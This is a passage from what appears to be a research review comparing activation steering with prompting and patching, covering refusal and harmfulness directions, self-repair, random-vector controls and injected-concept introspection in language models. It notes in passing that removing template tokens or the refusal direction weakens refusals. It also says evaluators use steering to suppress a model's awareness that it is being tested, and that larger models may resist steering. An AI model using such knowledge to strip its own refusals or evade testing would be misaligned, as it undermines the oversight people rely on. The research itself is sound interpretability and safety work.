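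The low figures for standard interventions are evidence only against the use of pathways that the test can detect. As a control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the wrong-mechanism successes in the planted models. It detected 80% to 94% of those that used visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones, and it detected no in-range cases in four of the eight combinations of model and task. The results could therefore look almost the same even if a large share of the standard successes in ordinary models depended on unusual combinations of normal neuron values.

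The test would also miss pathways that run through attention heads or earlier token positions, since it clamps only MLP neurons at the last token. It would probably miss the case that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 too. There the unusual step takes place inside the patched MLP block, which then writes a signal along nearly the same direction that the attention heads in layers 7 and 8 use in natural runs. The later layers could process this signal as they always do, with every neuron staying in its natural range. To discover that the block does not normally write this signal, a researcher has to look at its output in unpatched runs.

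## What a steering vector recreates, compared with a prompt

A prompt produces a behaviour in stages. When someone asks a chat model how to make a bomb, the model processes the request, represents it in some form as harmful, selects refusal as the response, and writes the refusal. A steering vector that makes the model refuse could act at any of these stages. If it sets the early state, the later stages may run as they do without steering. If it sets only a late signal, the model refuses without the representation of harm that normally leads to refusal, so the steered run is poor evidence of why the model refuses without steering.

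### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the judgement that a request is harmful and the decision to refuse it at different places in the prompt. Chat templates add a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction, and removing them may make a model stop refusing a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template.

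Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so separating harmfulness from refusal requires looking at their mistakes. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations closer to those of refused harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused had activations closer to those of accepted harmless requests. At the end of the template, activations grouped by whether the model refused.

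They then took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives a similar figure, 0.16, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

Adding either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the directions' effects by counting refusals. They designed the reply inversion task to separate these effects. They told the model what the user wanted, such as to make a cake, and asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to reply "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the request harmful should therefore reply "Certainly", whereas a push towards refusing makes "No" more likely.

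Without steering, the model answered "No" for the cake request. Steering with the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering with the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, since a vector that only triggered refusals would not produce "Certainly". The claim that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement has less support. The answer for the cake was already "No", so a vector that pushes towards "No" would hide any change in the judgement. In the bomb example on Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, adding the refusal direction also produces "No". This suggests that the direction favours refusing words whatever the question, but it does not show whether the judgement changes.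 One could check by measuring later activations along the harmfulness direction while adding the refusal direction.

One reader objected that a model that replies "No" here has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. If so, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal in this experiment. The researchers replied that the name describes the direction's function, which is to make the model print whichever tokens express refusal in the context. They granted that this may be shallower than true refusal, and left open whether models have any concept of declining to answer beyond printing such tokens. On this account, the refusal direction is a late signal, rather like the vectors in Gao and colleagues' experiment that changed which letter the model printed.

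Other refusal vectors seem to carry more content. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) derives one direction from refusals due to missing knowledge and another from refusals on safety grounds. Both generally raised the refusal rate on prompts the models would otherwise have accepted, and the choice of direction affected the reason the model gave. Peacocke's test requires this kind of match between the details of a cause and the details of its effect. Such differences can disappear if the steering is too strong. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several refusal directions that behave almost identically at high strength. At moderate strength, directions for safety and content policy raise the refusal rate steeply, while directions for requests that exceed the model's abilities or lack detail raise it more gradually.

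### What the examples put into a vector

A vector named after a concept may have picked up something that merely accompanies the concept in the examples. Correct answers, for instance, are often also the answers that the model already finds most likely. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, separated the two. They define the mass m(a) of an answer as the total probability of all the continuations that give it, and predict that steering increases

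log [m(a) / m(b)]

whenever a was the likelier answer to begin with, whether or not it is correct.

One experiment steered Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety. A vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured the wrong answer when the model already found that answer likelier. The vector seems to have strengthened whatever preference the model had. An ordinary test would not reveal this if the model got most of the questions right before steering. The experiment used only one model and two datasets, so vectors for correctness may work differently elsewhere, but it is simple to check any such vector separately on questions where the model initially prefers the wrong answer.

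The effect of a vector also depends on where in the text researchers collect the activations. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built vectors for behaviours such as mentioning cats, writing with many emoji and refusing. They took activations from prompts that asked for the behaviour, from answers that showed it, or from both together, and tried many layers and strengths for each. Averaged over three models, the best vectors from the last token of the prompt succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the best vectors averaged over all tokens of the answers alone. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends more on what the model is about to do than on what the text already contains.

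This doesn't settle whether their vectors set a concept or a late signal. By the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the instruction and begun to compute its answer, so the activation may contain traces of both. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test that can separate them. The researchers steered models with function vectors, which make a model perform a particular task, and then changed which output label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. If a vector had set the task itself, the model should still have been able to apply the new labels. The researchers also found no evidence that brief steering early in the run created a task state that then sustained itself.

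### A prompt as a shift in activations

An instruction in the prompt changes the activations at every later token, so one can describe prompting itself as a kind of steering. Heyman and Vandeputte, in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure this change directly. They first let the model write a reply under an instruction, such as one that asks for flattery. They then feed the same reply to the model without the instruction and subtract. For token i of the reply, at some layer,

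Δᵢ = hᵢ(with instruction) − hᵢ(without instruction)

Because the reply is the same in both runs, any difference comes from the instruction. Adding Δᵢ back at each token of the unprompted run would restore the prompted activations in that layer exactly. A steering vector αv does the same job only under two assumptions:

- All the shifts lie along one direction, so that Δᵢ = cᵢv for some number cᵢ.
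- The shifts have the same size at every token.

A prompt does not shift a model's activations by the same amount at every token. In Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to be sycophantic shifted them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, and Heyman and Vandeputte found similar patterns for other traits and models. This is perhaps because a flattering reply contains many words that any reply would contain.

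They therefore let the strength vary with the activation. Their replacement for the prompt adds

αλ(h)v, where λ(h) = ReLU(w · h + b)

and training chooses v, w and b. One version of the training minimises the squared distance from the prompted activations, and another makes the prompted reply more likely without regard to the activations. The table shows how strongly the replies expressed a trait (evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate, averaged, on a scale to 100) when each method's replies were as coherent as those from prompting. All the vectors except the differences of means come from training to match activations.

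| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering in a single layer clearly works better when the vector's strength imitates the uneven pattern of the prompt. With vectors in every layer, a constant strength works nearly as well, so a high trait score is not evidence that the intervention resembles what the prompt does.

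Heyman and Vandeputte measure the resemblance separately, as

error = ‖Δ(prompt) − Δ(steering)‖ / ‖Δ(prompt)‖

An error of 0 is a perfect match, and an error of 1 means that the steered activations are no closer to the prompted ones than unsteered activations are. Steered activations almost never match prompted ones exactly, so the size of the error matters. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the single-layer methods produced errors above 1 in the layer where they acted. The error fell below 1 in later layers, so the rest of the network partly corrected the unusual input. The vectors of varying strength applied in every layer did much better. From layer 10 onwards, they produced activations closer to the prompted ones than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did.

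That last comparison is the best evidence that vectors can recreate the state a prompt produces. It also suggests that an exact match is too strict a standard, given how much the states produced by two instructions with the same meaning differ. But the vectors were trained to minimise this distance, and adding them in every layer leaves less for the model's own layers to do. Reproducing the result of each stage this way doesn't show that one stage would have led to the next.

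The imitation worked less well for instructions about format. Phi-3 mini followed 72.5% of such instructions when they were in the prompt, 29.3% with a single-layer vector trained to match the prompted activations, and 62.8% with one trained only on the replies. For several types of instruction, training hardly brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that the prompt's shift does not lie along one direction. Training on the replies gives better control in these cases, but the vector presumably produces the format through a different internal process than the prompt does.

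### Whether steering and prompting share a mechanism

A steering vector's effects may soon join the route that a prompt would use, even if the vector enters the process in an unusual way. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effects of adding a refusal vector. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the change in the next token. They looked for a circuit, a set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the effect when everything outside it keeps its unsteered values. In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, about a tenth of the connections were enough.

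Cheng and colleagues made steering vectors for Gemma and Llama in three ways: taking a difference of means, training on example replies, and training on preferences between replies. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. The circuit for one vector also preserved most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice the size preserved less than 10%.

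Cheng and colleagues also tested which part of the attention mechanism the vector uses. An attention head computes scores, which determine how much each earlier token contributes, and values, which determine what it contributes. When they froze the scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. When they froze the values instead, it lost 64%. The vector therefore changes what the heads carry forward much more than which tokens they attend to.

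An instruction in a prompt can reach the tokens of the reply only if attention heads read it from the prompt. A steering vector adds the information at every token, so this step is unnecessary. The later steps could still be the same, but the circuits don't show whether they are, since each comes from comparing a steered run with an unsteered one. They are evidence that different refusal vectors act through the same pathway. To find out whether the model also uses that pathway when it refuses without steering, researchers would have to trace a circuit from ordinary harmful and harmless requests and swap it with these. The study is also limited to refusal, and all three vectors act in the same layer.

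The content of the vectors is another reason for caution. Cheng and colleagues translated into words the output that the vectors produce in individual attention heads, and found words for both refusal ("never", "forbidding") and harm ("malignant", "sickening"). The difference-of-means vector comes from comparing harmful requests, which the models mostly refuse, with harmless requests, which they mostly accept. It can therefore contain both the judgement that a request is harmful and the decision to refuse it, so its success does not show which of the two changed the models' behaviour.

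In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) argue from behaviour alone that in-context learning and steering share a mechanism. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether various statements were something it would say. They tried to make it answer like a narcissist, a psychopath or one of three other personas by putting up to 128 example answers in the prompt, by steering, or by both. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that simply favoured "Yes" could not have succeeded.

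Their model treats the persona as a hypothesis and uses Bayes' rule, by which the logarithm of the odds after seeing the evidence is a sum of two terms, one for the prior odds and one for the evidence. Steering shifts the prior by the same amount whatever the prompt, and examples add evidence with diminishing returns. With p for the probability of an answer that fits the persona, α for the steering strength and N for the number of examples, this gives (in slightly changed notation)

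log [p / (1 − p)] = kα + b + γN^β

where k, b, γ and β are numbers fitted to the data. The model becomes more likely than not to answer in character when the right-hand side reaches zero, at

N* = [−(kα + b) / γ]^(1/β)

With made-up values of k = 2, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the change requires (4/0.5)² = 64 examples without steering and (2/0.5)² = 16 with α = 1. A modest amount of steering can thus make a prompt take effect after far fewer examples. The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the observed probabilities for steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had left out when fitting it.

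The equation predicts control very well, but it doesn't require a shared mechanism. When there are only two possible answers, the log odds equal the difference between their logits. If the examples raised this difference through one set of components and the vector raised it through another, the two contributions would also add up. Bigelow and colleagues derive the sum by assuming that the model represents its belief in the persona along one direction, and that both methods move the activations along it. To test this directly, one could measure how far the examples move the activations along that direction, then hold the activations fixed along it and see whether the examples lose their effect.

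One finding by Bigelow and colleagues does not fit easily with the idea of a single belief. They computed vectors from prompts with several examples and scaled them to the same length as vectors from a single question, but the scaled vectors had a weaker effect. They call this result counter-intuitive and do not explain it. They fitted the equation to average probabilities, not single responses, and it applies only when steering is moderate. In some models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 mini, steering had no clear effect on the behaviour.

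### Which behaviours a vector can produce

If steering vectors reproduced what prompts do, we would expect them to succeed on roughly the same behaviours. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared the two on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts told the model who or what to be, and the vectors were differences between mean activations, added at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored how well the replies showed each behaviour, out of 100.

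| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak think that steering can amplify dispositions the model already has but can't supply knowledge that isn't active in the context. This seems plausible, because a prompt with Marie Curie's name lets the model retrieve facts about her and fit them to the question, whereas a single averaged vector has to replace the results of many such retrievals. Steered replies also scored an average of 44.0 for relevance to the question, against about 80 for prompted replies, so a high trait score doesn't necessarily mean that the model behaved as it would under a prompt. However, a difference of means in one layer was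 the weakest method in Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, and using vectors in every layer might narrow the gap for public figures.

The results also vary among behaviours of a similar kind. In a master's thesis, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 datasets of questions with two possible answers, using Llama 2 7B. Two properties of the training examples predicted how reliably a vector would work. The first is how well the individual pairs agree with the final vector v, which one can write as

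agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻), v)

The agreement is near 1 if every pair differs in about the same direction. If the pairs differ in many directions, the average difference may not resemble the difference in any one pair. The other property is how cleanly the positive and negative examples separate along v.

Bas and Novak, by contrast, found no relation between separation and success (a correlation of −0.045). The two studies may have measured different things. Bas and Novak used the raw gap between the averages, while Braun's measures include a discriminability index, which compares the gap with the spread of the examples. A large gap is of little use if both groups are so spread out that they overlap. Braun also judged success by the choice between two answers, while Bas and Novak judged it by free text.

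Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when the model does not represent the behaviour along a single direction. Researchers can check for this before steering. If agreement is low, they have reason to doubt that v corresponds to any one state that occurs in natural runs. High agreement shows that a single direction regularly accompanies the behaviour, but not whether that direction causes it.

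### Random vectors as controls

A large vector can change a model's behaviour just by disturbing the computation. To rule this out, researchers repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds two stricter controls, vectors made from the same examples with the labels shuffled and random vectors chosen to change the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all the controls stayed near zero. The paper notes that such an effect is specific to the vector's direction, but that this does not make the direction the model's only representation of the behaviour.

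The control's effect is not always near zero. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of "social" events in stories by OLMo, an open model, by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The researchers' vector still had a much larger effect in both directions, but they would have misjudged the size of that effect if they had compared it only with unsteered stories. They acknowledge that their single random direction is weak evidence about random directions in general.

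In *The Pain Axis* (2026), researchers steered a model with either a "pain" vector or, as a control, a random one, and offered it a button that promised relief. The model pressed the button again more often when it was a sham than when it was real, by 58 percentage points with the pain vector and 52 with the random vector. The researchers conclude that the gap depends on whether steering is on, and not on relief from pain. Without the control, the gap could have been read as the model trying to escape pain.

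They also compared steering with prompting, using 140 saved conversations in which users had insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model. The pain direction was active in these conversations without any steering, but in 560 choices the model never chose a button that only caused harm. Under steering, it chose that button 75% of the time. The direction may have been less active in the conversations than under steering, and the harmful option was extreme. Still, the model's choices under steering can't be used to predict what it does when a conversation activates the same direction.

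Random vectors can be too easy a comparison, because most of them look nothing like the activations a model computes. The experiments with function vectors included directions from other sources as well. On a scale where larger numbers mean more of the intended effect, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* gives these results for vectors of equal length:

| Model | Vector for the task | Random vector | Other structured vectors |
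|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.824 | between −0.316 and 0.085 | between −0.316 and 0.085 |
| Qwen | 0.544 | 0.175 | 0.612 to 0.665 |

In Qwen, the task vector works much better than the random one, but three vectors that were not meant for the task worked at least as well, so beating the random vector does not show that its effect is specific. In Llama, the effect does depend on using the right vector. But all of these vectors were much larger than the changes in natural runs, and the researchers do not take the result as evidence that steering recreates a natural activation.

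### Different vectors with the same effect

Controls can show that most vectors do not produce a behaviour, but several quite different ones may still do so. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why with a short argument. For a small steering strength, the change in the output is approximately

change in logits ≈ αJv

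where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that contains the rate at which each logit responds to each coordinate of the activation. As with the differences that a weight matrix turns into zero, adding any vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0 leaves this change as it was, so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. Suppose, for example, that there is one output and J = (1, 2, 0). The vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 5) and (−1, 1, 0) all change the output by α, although the first and last have a cosine similarity of −0.71. Observing the output can't tell a researcher which of them the model uses.

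Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector changed how strongly the text expressed the trait by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They also compared each difference-of-means vector with one from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores again differed little.

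The paper concludes more than these experiments support. J differs from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to satisfy Jv₀ = 0 for every prompt, and the proof does not show that such a vector exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of dimensions have no effect, but they base this on how little natural activations vary in those dimensions, and they acknowledge that they did not check it against J. But the output can respond strongly to a direction in which natural activations never vary, as the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' small network shows.

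Their own measurements of the logits also count against equivalence. In Qwen, steering towards formality moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9. The trait score stayed about the same while the output as a whole changed a great deal. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the vector with a random one moved the logits further still, by 57.8. But this replacement is a bigger change. If two vectors of length 1 are perpendicular, adding the second to the first is a change of length 1, whereas exchanging them is a change of length √2. On that basis alone, one would expect a ratio of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 between the two effects, and the ratios for Qwen's five traits lie between 0.67 and 0.73. (For Llama they are lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, so some of the effect there may be real.)

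A trait score still does not identify a single vector. Consistent with this, Braun found that seven ways of wording the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. How much this matters depends on what the extra component v₀ does. If v₀ has no effect on later layers, v and v + v₀ realise the same macro-level state, and it makes no difference which one a researcher finds.

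Two vectors can also have the same total effect through different pathways, one of them hidden. The output would not reveal this, just as it did not in the three-unit circuit, where steering worked through a unit that natural runs never use. Tracing the effect through the intermediate layers could reveal it. For refusal, Cheng and colleagues traced the circuits and found that vectors with a cosine similarity as low as 0.10 can work through mostly the same connections.

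## Backup mechanisms and the model's reaction to an implanted state

An intervention's effect depends partly on how the rest of the network responds. Another component may already be producing the behaviour, or may start producing it when the usual one fails. The model may also react to the implanted state, for instance by dropping the topic it suggests or by reporting that something is odd. A researcher who overlooks these responses can miss a normal cause, or credit the implanted state with effects that come from the model's reaction to it.

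### Restoring and disrupting a behaviour

Patching can run in two directions between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. A restoring patch, which interpretability researchers call denoising, copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour comes back. A disrupting patch, which they call noising, copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour disappears. If the behaviour is answering "Paris", copying the Louvre activation into the Colosseum run is a restoring patch.

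Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show that the two directions of patching can give opposite results. In both circuits, components A and B feed into C, which drives the output. A, B and C are all 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Circuit | Restoring A | Disrupting A |
|---|---|---|
| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1, so the behaviour returns | 0 OR 1 = 1, so nothing changes |
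| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0, so nothing changes | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the behaviour disappears |

The results for B are the same. Someone who uses only disrupting patches will therefore find neither A nor B in the OR circuit, and someone who uses only restoring patches will find neither in the AND circuit.

One example of an AND circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head's original output does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's original activation does, although the neuron is only the last step of the circuit.

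### Overdetermination and pre-emption

The OR case is an old philosophical problem for the simplest counterfactual test of causation, on which A caused C if C would not have happened without A. Suppose two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The prisoner would have died without the first shot and also without the second, so the test implies that neither shot killed him. In pre-emption, only one of the two potential causes acts. Suppose an assassin shoots her victim while a colleague stands by, ready to fire if she loses her nerve. The victim would have died without her shot, so the test implies that she did not kill him, although there is little doubt that she did.

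Overdetermination and pre-emption also both violate List and Menzies' second condition for a difference-making cause, that the effect is absent in relevantly similar situations without the cause. In a network, the effect still occurs in both cases when A is disrupted, but the normal mechanism includes both components under overdetermination and only A under pre-emption.

To see how a researcher could tell them apart, let P be 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one, and suppose that B is a backup that works only when A is silent:

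B = P AND NOT A

C = A OR B

In the clean run, A is 1, the backup B is 0 and C is 1. Disrupting A switches B on, so C stays at 1. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock and the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl have proposed, roughly, holding the backup at the value it had in the clean run. With B frozen at 0, disrupting A turns C off, which identifies A as the cause. If A and B overdetermine C, B is already 1 in the clean run, so C stays at 1 when A is disrupted with B frozen.

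A restoring patch on B also distinguishes the two cases, because it copies B's value from the clean run. That value is 1 if B was contributing and 0 if B was an idle backup, so the patch restores the behaviour only if B was contributing. However, a steering vector that pushes B to 1 would produce the behaviour in both cases. An idle backup is therefore a hidden pathway that is part of the model's own design.

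The frozen run correctly picks out the normal cause, but it also has a drawback. It combines a silent A with an idle B on a clean prompt, a combination of activations the network would never produce by itself.

### Self-repair

Real models compensate for lost components. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the attention heads that GPT-2 uses to copy the right name in sentences about Mary and John, and found that other heads took over part of the work. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues described a more general version, which they called the Hydra effect. When they disabled one layer, later layers made up for much of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at about 70%, so removing a component that raised a logit by X would lower that logit by only about 0.3X.

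Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that such self-repair occurs in models of various families and sizes. It was imperfect and varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. Part of it came from the rescaling step before the output. Removing a head's contribution can shorten the residual stream, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left. This part needs no backup component, so compensation alone doesn't show that the model has one.

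Vaidyanathan and colleagues remeasured the heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. They disabled heads by replacing their activations with those from a prompt with different names. One backup head contributed 0.05 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.31 once the name-copying heads were disabled. Another went from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But three of the four backup heads that most resemble the name-copying heads had about the same effect in both conditions, so they do not seem to compensate for the disabled heads.

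Disabling more of the model can even do less damage. Without the 26 heads of the known circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but without any of the model's 144 heads it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 when the circuit is working and subtract 1.08 when it isn't. It makes little sense to ask how much those heads contribute without specifying the state of the circuit. (Self-repair can also distort Liu and Chen's clamping test.)

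### The interaction inside a patching effect

The gap between the two patching directions has an exact form. For any component, let

restoring effect = Y restored − Y corrupted

disrupting effect = Y clean − Y disrupted

where Y is the output, such as the logit difference, in each of the four runs. Then

disrupting effect = restoring effect + interaction

interaction = Y clean − Y disrupted − Y restored + Y corrupted

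For component A in the OR circuit, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which cancels the restoring effect of 1. In the AND circuit, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the restoring effect is 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the standard estimate of a component's effect, which comes from disrupting patches, includes this interaction. Researchers have usually read that estimate as the effect of the component alone.

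If the later computation is smooth, the exact formula is

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the later computation. In the earlier example, where the output was a × b, a rose from 1 to 3 and b from 1 to 2. The relevant curvature is 1, so the interaction should be 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. Restoring a raises the output from 1 to 3, a gain of 2, while disrupting it lowers the output from 6 to 2, a loss of 4. The difference is 2, as expected.

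Similar prompts should therefore give similar results in both directions. In GPT-2 small, the two ways of ranking attention heads correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the names task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used new ones. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with new names was only 0.15.

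The head with the largest restoring effect on the names task, 2.575, had an interaction of −2.281. Disrupting it therefore had an effect of only 0.294, the twelfth largest. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name showed the reverse pattern. All nine were in the top 26 when ranked by disrupting effect, but only one was when ranked by restoring effect, because a corrupted prompt without a repeated name contains nothing for these heads to detect. The sign of the interaction doesn't identify the type of circuit, though, because it was also positive for two heads that push towards the wrong name and whose effect other heads partly counteract.

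Neither direction of patching measures the normal cause directly. A disrupting patch starts from a run in which the behaviour occurs naturally, but redundancy can hide the component's role. A restoring patch shows what a redundant component can do, but in a run on another prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic. A large interaction suggests that the component's apparent importance depends on the prompt or on other components.

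### Recovery from steering

A steered model generating a long answer also reads what it has written so far, and may respond to it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while boosting a sparse autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic at every token. They set the strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to discuss standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a fairly good explanation of probability. The steering was still active during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to an optical law.

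Such recoveries are rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1% of steered answers. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Telling the 70B model to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its rate of successful recovery to 14.8%.

The off-topic text alone can make the model restart, so a restart does not show that the model detects the vector. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic opening to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half for the steered model. Steering thus seems to make recovery harder.

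It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. On a separate relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 with no on-topic opening, and 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matched length. Text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The unexplained half may be an overestimate. If the 447 episodes in the comparison were all successful recoveries, as their definition of the effect implies, the corrected texts scored well partly because the researchers selected them for scoring well.

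The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that models will resist steering more as they improve. Steering works only within a range of strengths, because the model recovers if the vector is too weak and becomes incoherent if it is too strong. The author expects this range to disappear, which would matter for safety testing because evaluators use steering to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. The author tested the idea by steering Gemma 3 models of different sizes towards "owl" and asking what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The range was narrower in larger models, and the largest became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

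Readers objected that this was the simplest form of steering, and suggested better vectors and more layers. One reader, using a different method, had seen no clear loss of effect in models of up to 12 billion parameters. The author replied that having to keep inventing better methods would itself be a problem. The trial also used only a handful of factual questions, so it is weak evidence of active resistance. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more redundant circuits. That would make this another OR case, in which the vector disturbs one route to "falcon" and the others still produce the answer. Another reader attributed the resistance to self-repair. Under either explanation, a failed steering attempt doesn't show that the targeted state has no role in natural runs.

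### How often models report an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models can report an implanted state. He told them that researchers can inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The injected vector for a word such as "bread" was the activation on "Tell me about bread" minus the average activation for other words. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

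Several groups have repeated the experiment. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) used large Qwen and Llama models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B with and without the direction that makes it refuse requests. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (*Did I See It or Think It?*, 2026) gave the same model a blank grey image and asked what it saw as well as what it "thought".

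| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4–54%, depending on layer | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32%, depending on layer | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, text | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, text, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, grey image | 44.7% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

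The strengths and scoring rules differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. (With a stronger injection, the unmodified Gemma reported about 39% in the text experiment.)

Steering may make models more likely to say "yes", which could explain part of the effect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small open models, injection raised the score of "Yes" just as much on unrelated control questions, which explained the whole effect. Lindsey found no such increase in Claude. Lederman and Mahowald's results fall in between. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, it also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either of these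 at that layer, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect.

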